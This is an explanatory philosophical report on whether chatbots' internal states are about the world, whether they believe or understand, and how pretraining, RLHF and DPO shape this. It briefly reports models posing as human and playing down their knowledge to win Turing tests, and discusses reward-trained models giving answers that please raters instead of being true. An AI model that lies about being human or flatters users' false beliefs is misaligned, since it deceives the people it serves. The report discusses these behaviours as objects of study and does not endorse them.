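# Do fine-tuned language models understand, and are their states directed at truth?

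## What is being asked, and how chatbots are trained

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When asked for the capital of Poland, a chatbot answers "Warsaw". The answer is correct, but philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether anything inside the model represents the city, whether its word "Warsaw" refers to the city, and whether it believes its answer. Much of the disagreement concerns a later round of training, in which developers adjust the model using human ratings and answer keys. Some philosophers think this training gives the model's internal states the function of matching the facts. Others think it mostly teaches the model to give answers people like, or that no training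 of this sort could supply meaning.

### Five questions about one answer

The Warsaw case raises at least five questions, and people who argue about chatbots often slide from one to another.

- Is some state inside the network about Warsaw, as a dot on a map is about a town?
- Does the word "Warsaw" on the screen refer to the city?
- Does the system believe that Warsaw is the capital of Poland?
- Does it understand the question and its own answer?
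- Is it conscious, so that being it feels like something?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Rats, for example, have inner states that represent places, but no words for those places. A rat's brain contains place cells, each of which fires most when the animal is in one particular spot. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) treats these cells as perhaps the most famous example of an inner structure that represents the world by mirroring it. Words can also refer without any inner representation. "Warsaw" on a railway timetable refers to the city, though nothing inside the timetable represents anything. The philosopher Emma Borg thinks chatbots are partly like this. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), she holds that a chatbot's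 sentences inherit ordinary meaning from the human linguistic community, but that the system lacks the aboutness of its own that agency or conscious understanding would need.

A belief is more than a state that represents something. Early stages of human vision, for example, represent edges and contrasts that the person has no beliefs about. Beliefs also stay fairly stable however one asks about them, and they combine with desires to guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, find strong evidence that language models have states that represent things, but doubt that these states are beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt.

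Understanding is also different from belief. A child who has memorized a list of capitals may well believe that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and bet on it in a quiz, with little idea of what a capital is. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *Post on “The Vector Grounding Problem”* that some internal states of chatbots are about the world, but add that this does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

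In a survey of US adults that Millière and Buckner cite, 67 per cent attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, but most philosophers and cognitive scientists who have written on the question think current models are unlikely to be conscious. Some hold that consciousness depends on a living, metabolising body. Others point out that the usual network design lacks features that leading theories of consciousness require, such as feedback loops that sustain an internal state. Neither reason bears directly on whether a model's inner state is about Warsaw, unless, as some philosophers hold, only conscious beings can have states with meaning of their own.

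Not everyone accepts that the questions can be separated so cleanly. Cappelen and Dever, again in the survey's account, start from the fact that a chatbot answers questions. They argue that answering makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that the chatbot answered also justifies us in attributing beliefs and intentions to it. A critic can reply that "answers" may imply as little about beliefs and intentions here as it does when we say that a calculator gives the answer. The inference from behaviour to belief therefore needs its own argument, and theirs is one candidate.

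### Aboutness, and whose it is

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something, which has no special connection to intending. A belief about Warsaw has intentionality, and so do a photograph of Warsaw, a fear of missing the Warsaw train and the sentence "Warsaw is in Poland". The content of a state or sentence is what it is about, or what it represents as being the case. Content of the second kind can be true or false. For example, the sentence "Kraków is the capital of Poland" is false because Kraków is not the capital. Anyone who claims that a network's inner state represents Warsaw must therefore explain what it would mean for that state to misrepresent Warsaw, and the rival theories of content are mostly attempts to explain this.

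Something has derived meaning if it is about something only because people interpret it that way. The ink in an atlas, for example, is about Polish cities because people draw and read maps by shared conventions. A traveller's belief that Warsaw lies ahead seems to have original meaning, since nobody has to interpret the traveller's brain for the belief to be about Warsaw. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in an earlier generation of AI programs could acquire meaning of their own instead of inheriting it from human interpreters. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that language models compute with.

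People are involved at every step of making and using a chatbot, but that alone does not show that its meaning is derived. A reader's comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's post argues that it does: humans write the training text, set the targets and interpret the output, so all the meaning enters from outside. But a state can owe its origin to human purposes without needing a human to interpret it now. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for herding, which explains why the dogs have the perceptual skills they have, yet a dog can see a sheep without a shepherd interpreting its brain. The comment's deeper claim, that no causal story of any kind could amount to meaning, would apply to sheepdogs and people as well, and it needs separate support.

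### Three ways of being directed at truth

"Directed at truth" can mean at least three things, one of which is reliability. Tree rings are a reliable guide to a tree's age, and a chatbot is reliable about capitals if it names the right one for most countries and most phrasings of the question.

Being directed at truth can also mean having the function of fitting the facts. Tree rings are a reliable record of a tree's age, but nothing shaped them for that purpose, so a tree with a missing ring has not made a mistake. A fuel gauge that sticks at half full is no longer reliable, but it is wrong because its function is still to show how much fuel is left.

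Being directed at truth can also mean caring about it, as a conscientious witness does who checks a diary before answering, admits to not remembering, and corrects the record later. This report uses "truth-directed" in the sense that applies to a fuel gauge, which doesn't care about truth. From here on, a state is truth-directed if it has the function of fitting the facts, whether or not it usually succeeds and whether or not anyone cares.

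Engineers had to draw the same distinctions for practical reasons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, whose training method was later used for ChatGPT with slight changes. The researchers wanted the model to be honest, but they could not measure honesty because they had no way to compare its output with its "belief". They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether its statements were true. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain nothing absent from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3, the model it started from. It also gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written partly to elicit false answers from GPT-3. These results show that the model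 became more reliable, but they don't establish whether any state in the network acquired a function, let alone a concern.

### From text predictor to chatbot

To judge whether training could give a state such a function, one has to know what each stage of training rewards.

In pre-training, the first stage, software splits a huge body of text, often trillions of words, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary given the tokens so far, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that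 determine its output, slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After "The capital of Poland is", the probability of "Warsaw" rises because people usually finish the sentence that way. If the text had consistently used "Kraków" there, the same procedure would have favoured "Kraków".

The product is a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if listing quiz questions. The base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, had not been trained to answer questions, but it could still complete a factual sentence correctly. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with "George W. Bush", followed by unrelated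 text about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

Everything after this is post-training, which usually begins with fine-tuning on examples. People, or nowadays often other models, write prompts with good responses, and the model trains on them with the same penalty as before. The data are different, though, and only the tokens of the response count towards the penalty. InstructGPT used about 13,000 such prompts, and Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million examples. The model now replies "The capital of France is Paris" and stops.

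Imitation has a limit, since it shows the model specific answers without telling it which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, supplies that comparison. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The contractors ranked them, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. From these the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward r. The link between rewards and human choices is

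P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each an even chance of being the rater's choice. If one answer's reward is one point higher, its chance is about 73 per cent, and if it is two points higher, about 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

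The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The objective is to maximise the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, that grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the earlier, example-trained model. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements, and a language model optimised too strongly for its score learns to produce answers that score well without being good. The approximation is rough from the start. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and its reward model predicted the preferences of raters whose choices were not used to train it about 70 per cent of the time.

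The formula has no term for truth. A false statement lowers the reward to the extent that raters notice it and object to it. The contractors had instructions to weigh truthfulness, but when the criteria conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which appeared in 2023, reaches for the same objective with no separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra that Lambert works through. For any given reward, one can solve for the model that best balances reward against drift. That model takes the earlier model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e raised to the power r/β, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities:

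r(A) = β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) + a constant for the prompt,

where π is the new model and π₀ the earlier one. Put this into the preference formula and the constant cancels, because only differences matter there. What remains is a quantity one can train on directly. The new model should raise the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the earlier model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Since the evidence is still a record of who preferred what, DPO does nothing to replace the rater's judgement with the facts. It also has a quirk that matters to anyone who wants to say what training selected. In practice it often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one further, and some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to responses that nobody compared.

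Training on checkable answers replaces the rater with a program. The model tries a problem many times, the program compares each result with an answer key or runs the code the model wrote, and the algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. This sometimes repeats hundreds or thousands of times over the same problems. Many developers keep only the problems that the model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, since the algorithm can't learn from attempts that all succeed or all fail. According to Lambert, many recent systems also drop the drift penalty, because a correct answer is harder to fake than a high score from a reward model. Success in this training depends on being right, but the problems come mostly from mathematics and programming, so they seldom test factual claims such as those about Polish cities.

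Chatbots pass through several of these stages, sometimes more than once. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, was fine-tuned on examples, trained at length on problems with checkable answers, fine-tuned again, and finally trained with both checkable problems and reward models of human preference. Some developers in 2026 train several specialist models and then train one final model to match them. Several kinds of training have therefore acted on any state in the finished network, and it may be hard to say which of them explains why the state is there.

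Researchers also disagree about how much post-training changes a model. The influential superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and ability in pre-training, and that post-training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. Lambert thinks this was a fair reading of small experiments in 2023 but is wrong as a general account, since reinforcement learning on mathematics can teach a base model to reason at length and raise its scores on many other tests. The evidence from computing time is mixed. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 147,000 hours of chip time, compared with 2.8 million for pre-training its base model, but reinforcement learning's share has grown quickly since. Even if the hypothesis were true, it would not settle much about the Warsaw question. Training that only strengthens existing states might still shape what later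 states are for, just as breeders who only choose among existing dogs shape what later dogs are for.

### "It only predicts the next word"

People often dismiss all five questions by saying that a language model just predicts the next word. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has called this "an engineering fact", though without concluding that models cannot solve new problems. Others do draw that sort of conclusion. They argue that because developers pre-trained the model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, so it cannot reason or do anything else sophisticated. Millière and Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy.

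They object that the inference leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for something other than prediction, and that it treats the training target as a complete description of what the system does. A network can get better at predicting the next token by learning to do other things, such as translating or working out a sum. Finding out whether it has learned to do them requires examining the trained network. Sceptics can still argue that the network relies on memorised text, but that claim has to be checked in the same way.

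Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that if we can dismiss a language model as just predicting tokens, we could as well say that it just crunches numbers, since the machine only does arithmetic. They suggest that nobody is tempted to say this because developers tuned the arithmetic to predict tokens successfully, and that history makes "token predictor" the better description. But developers then tuned the same network to answer questions, so by the same reasoning "question answerer" has a claim to be a good description too. On this view, a new use changes what a thing is for only when the thing is also redesigned for that use. They compare the model to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as one. WD-40, by contrast, was designed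 to displace water. People also use it as a lubricant, but its makers seem never to have reworked the basic product for lubrication, so it remains a water displacer that happens to lubricate.

They also make an argument about explanation. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Only the first can identify who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. Both models predict the next token, so next-token prediction cannot explain this difference.

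The argument from redesign assumes that a thing's function depends on its history, which some philosophers reject. The argument from explanation does not need that assumption, and together they are enough to refute the claim that chatbots are "just" next-token predictors. They do not show that any state in a chatbot is about Warsaw, or that the function post-training adds has to do with truth. Grzankowski and colleagues list an agreeable tone and answers that satisfy the user among the things developers might optimise a model for. A network could become very good at both while giving the wrong capital of Poland to users who do not know the right one.

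## The Turing test, the Chinese Room and the octopus

A pleasant conversation is therefore weak evidence that anything inside a chatbot represents Poland. Since 1950 philosophers and computer scientists have argued about how much a conversation can prove, mostly through imaginary cases such as a parlour game, a man in a locked room and an octopus on a telegraph line. In each case, we can ask whether the system's behaviour justifies concluding that it thinks, understands, or means anything by its words.

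### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to be worth discussing, and proposed a game to replace it. A man and a woman, both out of sight, give typed answers to an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead them. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version that later became standard, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

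Typed answers hide the machine's body but let the interrogator ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a chess problem and a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. In another, the witness is asked to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621 after half a minute. The correct sum is 105,721. Whether or not Turing intended the mistake, it would help a machine pass as human, because people make mistakes in arithmetic.

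Turing accepted that a machine might lose the imitation game even though it was doing something that deserves to be called thinking, because its thinking was so different from ours. Failure would therefore prove little, though success would prove more. He predicted that in about fifty years machines would play well enough that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human.

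*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports controlled trials of the game, whose results first came out in 2025. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, and after at most five minutes said which was the person. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid workers from the online platform Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, which gave 1,023 usable games. The language models GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 played under two kinds of instructions. The short kind told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The longer kind added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the trials also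 included GPT-4o, with the short instructions, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with simple hand-written rules. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the AI as the human.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
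| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Interrogators guessing at random would pick the machine as the human 50 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona exceeded that rate, so interrogators picked it more often than they picked the actual human. A rate near 50 per cent could also mean that interrogators weren't paying attention, but ELIZA's low score shows that the same interrogators could usually spot a weak machine. A third trial ran for fifteen minutes with 205 other participants. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of its games, Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

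The three-party design also removes a bias in the simpler version, where the interrogator meets one witness and says whether it is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used the simpler version and found that people judged GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time, but judged real people human only 67 per cent of the time. Interrogators inclined to call every witness human would raise both figures. In the three-party design, that inclination cancels out because the interrogator must choose which of two witnesses is human.

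Language models have therefore passed the test in its standard form, and Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late. His threshold was low, though. An interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time mistakes the machine for the human the other 30 per cent, and ELIZA came within three points of that 30 per cent among the Prolific workers.

Turing thought that if we cannot tell the two witnesses apart, we have no grounds for calling one intelligent and not the other. That would be a good argument if interrogators judged by intelligence, but in Jones and Bergen's study they mostly did not. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts concerned linguistic style, such as a typo. One interrogator judged ELIZA to be human on the grounds that an AI would not be so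 rude. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

To win the Turing test, a machine has to say falsely that it is human, and it helps to show less knowledge than it could. Some of the most accurate verdicts in the trials were based on a witness not knowing something that any AI should know. In UC San Diego's news release about the trials, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying" for the models. Lying well may take understanding, since a good liar keeps track of what the other person believes. But in these trials the researchers wrote the persona, and the same models lost most of their games without it.

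### Blockhead

Better interrogators would improve the test by asking harder questions and ignoring the typos. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no such improvement would be enough. He described a machine that responds sensibly to anything anyone might type to it but has no intelligence at all.

The construction works because a conversation of limited length has a finite number of possible versions. A large team of programmers, with unlimited patience and funding, goes through every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour and keeps those that read as a conversation in which the second party's replies make sense. They might model the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these strings. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints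 its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up.

Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead. Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun in advance. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters thought of them. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

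Block denied that his argument would credit every computer's intelligence to the people who designed it. If engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, he argued, the intelligence would belong to the machine, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child even if good parents had a lot to do with it. He also didn't require a machine to work the way we do, since Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent. He ruled out only some kinds of process, including looking up stored replies.

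Nobody could build Blockhead. Even if the interrogator typed only 100 words in the hour and chose each from only ten possibilities, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to prepare for, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was arguing about what intelligence is. But the size of the list matters for what passing the test is evidence for. No real machine could store it, so one that handles arbitrary questions sensibly must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations.

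Language models have far fewer weights than the words they train on, so they cannot simply store what they read. Millière and Buckner cite research showing that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity for this is limited and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data. Models are therefore not literally Blockheads, but a model might still succeed only on problems close to ones it has seen, by blending remembered examples, and fail when someone changes the problem in a way that matters. Researchers can test for this by altering the problems or by studying the network's internal workings. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point to studies that found circuits inside models that carry out multi-step symbolic reasoning. Such circuits are closer to the general methods Block had in mind than to his list of strings,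 although he admitted that he could not say exactly what kind of processing intelligence requires.

### The Chinese Room

Block's argument leaves open the possibility that a better program would be intelligent. The philosopher John Searle (1980) argued against this possibility in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He rejected what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He took his example from a group at Yale whose program answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they answer no, although the story never says so, and the program could do the same.

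Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read or even tell from Japanese. A rule book in English tells him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, going by their shapes alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and his own output answers. The rules are so good that the answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Yet he does not understand a word. The argument has three premises:

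1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran the program would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.

So running the program is not enough for understanding. Searle thought the same was true of any program, because a person could follow it with just as little understanding.

As a test, the Chinese Room is very different from Turing's. The man's answers are stipulated to be perfect, so no machine's performance could count against Searle. A language model fits the story as well as the Yale program did. Its rules come from training rather than from a programmer, but running it is still arithmetic that someone could do on paper. With 100 billion weights and roughly one multiplication for each, at one multiplication a second, the first token of the reply would take more than three thousand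 years. Searle's argument doesn't depend on speed, but speed does affect how far to trust intuitions about what would be going on in such a room, because nobody has encountered anything like it.

The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. On this view premise 2, taken strictly, is false, because the man doesn't run the program by himself. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the man, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

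That answer relies on an unreliable inference, from "the man doesn't understand" to "no part of the man understands". A man may not know his blood sugar level even though cells in his pancreas respond to it accurately. Searle considered the suggestion that the memorised program forms a second subsystem that understands Chinese, alongside the one that understands English. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. His opponents deny that the Chinese subsystem knows only this, so he is restating his view without supporting it.

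Searle made a stronger objection when he asked why anyone should believe in the second subsystem. The only reason given was that the system answers correctly, and whether correct answers are enough was the point in dispute. He added that if having inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for a mind, his stomach would have one too, since it processes information under some description. Neither side can persuade the other unless defenders of the systems reply can explain why some processes are meaningful and others, such as digestion, are not.

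The robot reply begins an account by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle pointed out that this gives up the claim that the program alone is enough for understanding. He also thought the reply failed on its own terms. If some of the Chinese symbols reaching the man came from the robot's camera, and some of those he handed out moved its legs, he would not know this and would understand no more than before. But the reply attributes understanding to the robot, so Searle's appeal to the man inside it faces the same difficulty as before.

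According to the brain-simulator reply, a program that copied every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker would understand whatever the speaker understands. Searle responded by imagining the man operating a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man turns taps according to the rule book until Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the formal pattern of the firings and leave out what the firings cause. Most people will find it hard to believe that the pipes understand, but that doesn't settle the question, because someone told for the first time that a kilo and a half of tissue understands Chinese might find that hard to believe too.

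These answers rest on Searle's view of where understanding comes from. He thought that machines can think, because brains are machines and they think. Their biological structure has the causal power to produce perception, understanding and other states with intentionality, and anything else that understands must have equal power to produce such states. Martians made of different stuff might have it, and so might some artefact. Searle considered this an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But he argued that a program cannot supply this power, because the same program can run on water pipes.

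Biologists know what photosynthesis produces, so they can check whether a new chemical process produces it. Searle's view gives no comparable way to test a chatbot for understanding, because he did not say which properties of neurons matter or how to find out whether a silicon chip has them. His view does give a reason to doubt the argument that a chatbot understands because it runs the right program. But it leaves open whether something else about the chatbot, such as its history or its connections with the world, might give it understanding.

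### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad's 1990 version of the problem focuses on those connections. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell it with a learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up a string of symbols and finds only more strings to look up, an endless process Harnad called the merry-go-round. He called the question of how symbols could have meaning of their own the symbol grounding problem.

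The dictionary case tests whether relations among symbols are enough to fix what the symbols are about. They would be enough if a learner with only the dictionary could come to use the Chinese word for "horse" to mean horses. That seems hopeless, and unlike the Chinese Room, the case points to what is missing, which is some link between at least a few of the symbols and the things they stand for. Whether the learner is made of neurons or silicon makes no difference.

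Language models compute with vectors rather than shuffling symbols by explicit rules, and training places the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts close together. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this does not solve the problem by itself. If a model relates vectors only to other vectors, they are no better connected to the world than symbols defined only by other symbols. A training corpus is also much richer than a dictionary. It includes weather reports, recipes, quarrels and eyewitness accounts, most of which people wrote in response to something that happened. This gives the text an indirect causal link to the world, but a learner might still pick up the patterns in the text without any of its states being about what produced them.

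### The octopus and the coconut catapult

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models with a story. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the castaways discuss, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one castaway in place of the other.

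Bender and Koller drew two conclusions, and they need separate treatment. One concerns meaning. Millière and Buckner report their position as the claim that language models cannot learn meaning, because the necessary connection between language and the world is missing from what they learn from. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn what words mean is to learn how they connect with something outside language.
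2. The octopus learns only from the signals and their patterns, as a language model learns only from text.
3. Signals and their patterns do not reveal that connection.
4. So neither the octopus nor the language model learns what words mean.

They also stressed that the octopus has no communicative intent, meaning that it isn't trying to tell the castaways anything. This is a further reason to deny that its messages mean something, and it would remain even if the steps above contained a fault.

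They also predicted that the octopus would reveal its ignorance if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, or about any other concrete thing it had never come across, because it would fail to give a suitable answer. This prediction has turned out wrong for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that current models often give plausible replies to such questions, and they expect a superintelligent octopus to do even better. In their version of the story, the castaways may never notice the switch.

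The comparison between Bender and Koller's octopus and a language model is loose. The octopus has overheard only two people chatting, while a language model has read a large part of the internet, including a good deal about catapults and coconuts. An octopus with only the castaways' messages might well fail, as they predicted. But the prediction was interesting because it was supposed to show a limit on learning from text, and for this kind of question more text was enough to overcome that limit.

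The failed prediction doesn't refute the claim about meaning, since none of the four steps depends on catapults. But the claim does lose some support. When the octopus was expected to fail, its lack of meaning explained an observable failure. In the revised story there is no such failure to explain, so anyone who rejects the octopus's messages as meaningless has to rely on the four steps alone. Philosophers who think a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and concepts can challenge premise 1, and those who think text passes on the reference its human writers gave it can challenge premise 3. Premise 2 is true of pre-training, but chatbots also go through further training.

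### Rewarding the octopus for the truth

Suppose that the castaways discover the octopus and decide to use it. One of them describes the pools on her island and asks which are safe to drink from. The octopus, which has listened to years of messages about pools, rain and upset stomachs, sends an answer. She drinks, and lowers a crab into the water only if the answer proves true. Signalling patterns that earn crabs become more frequent, and the others die out. In time the octopus is nearly always right, even about pools she has not described before.

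This changes premise 2. The octopus now learns from something besides signals, because whether a crab arrives depends on the water. Suppose both castaways falsely believed that still pools are safe, and often said so. An octopus that only continued their messages would keep calling still pools safe, but one that lived on crabs would stop. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue similarly that fine-tuning a chatbot for factual accuracy can favour internal states that respond to how things are, and that the outputs those states produce are then meaningful whether or not anyone interprets them. Their argument relies on a theory that ties what a state is about to its selected function, which is roughly what the state did that led to its being kept during learning. If the theory is right, some state in the octopus is now about whether a pool is safe, and it is mistaken when it represents an unsafe pool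 as safe. The octopus would also escape Harnad's merry-go-round without ever seeing a pool, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a system needs a body or a camera for its states to be about the world.

Feedback training does not affect other premises. The octopus may want crabs without wanting to inform anybody, so anyone who thinks that meaning requires communicative intent will give the same verdict as before. In the Chinese Room, the closest thing to feedback training would be an editor who checks the answers against the facts and rewrites the rule book whenever one is false. The man would follow the new rules but understand no more than before, so premise 3 of Searle's argument stands. Someone who holds that feedback creates meaning can still accept Searle's conclusion that a program is not enough by itself, since they think its history of correction matters as well. They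 disagree with his later claim that understanding depends on causal powers like the brain's, because a record of past corrections adds nothing to those powers.

Blockhead's programmers could likewise delete every string in which the machine gives a false answer. It would then always be right about Warsaw, but it would be no more intelligent than before. So rewarding true answers can't make just any process intelligent. Such rewards might still give the remaining strings the function of fitting the facts. Some readers will take this as a sign that such functions are too easy to acquire to amount to meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that they never claimed that having states about the world brings understanding.

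Rewards for accuracy probably make a machine worse at the imitation game, because it loses if it instantly adds 34,957 to 70,764 correctly and admits to being a computer program when asked.

The revised octopus story generously assumes that the castaway drinks before she rewards the octopus. If she is busy, or cannot check the answer from her island, she may lower a crab for any answer that sounds sensible. The octopus would then do best by learning what sounds sensible to her, including answers that match her false beliefs about still pools.

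## What makes an internal state about the world

The claim that the rewarded octopus has a state about pool water depends on a theory of content, as would any similar claim about a chatbot. Most philosophers in this debate want that theory to be naturalistic. This means it can use causes, statistics and history to explain how a state can be about something and how it can be wrong, but it can't use what anybody means or understands, because meaning is what it has to explain.

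The chatbot debate draws most on the theories of Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea. These theories differ in detail, but three conditions recur in them. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the state because of that information, and evolution or learning kept the state because it carried that information.

### Information and use

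Smoke carries information about fire, because anyone who sees smoke is less uncertain about whether there is a fire. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this precise with a standard measure, the mutual information of two variables:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

H(X) is the entropy of X, or the average uncertainty about its value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. If Y is independent of X, H(X | Y) equals H(X), and Y carries zero information about X.

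Information in this sense is too common to make something a representation, since every effect carries some information about its causes. The measure is also symmetric. A fire carries as much information about the smoke as the smoke does about the fire, yet nobody thinks the fire represents the smoke.

Requiring the system to use the information removes most of these cases. Cells at an early stage of vision meet this requirement because they respond to edges in the scene, and later stages use their activity to find things such as food. But the use must depend on the information. A driver navigating with a map of Toronto uses the information it carries, whereas someone mopping up spilt milk with the map uses only the paper.

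### The frog and the black speck

A frog by a pond snaps at small dark things that fly past because cells in its eye respond to them. Nearly all of these things are flies, but an air-gun pellet triggers the same response. We would naturally say that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly. But if the frog's state is about whatever causes it, the state is about flies-or-pellets, and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a horse that someone sees in poor light and takes for a dog. If both dogs and horses in poor light cause the state, a theory that appeals only to causes can't explain why the state is about dogs alone.

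Measuring how much information a state carries doesn't explain why a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. Suppose that over twenty moments a fly passes in ten, a pellet in two and nothing in the other eight, and that the frog's cells fire whenever something small and dark goes by. Their firing then carries about 0.61 bits of information about whether there is a fly, and about 0.97 bits about whether there is a small dark thing. If a state were about whatever it carries the most information about, the frog's state would be about small dark things, and swallowing a pellet would again be no mistake. Requiring that the frog also use the information doesn't change this, because it uses the information when it snaps at the pellet.

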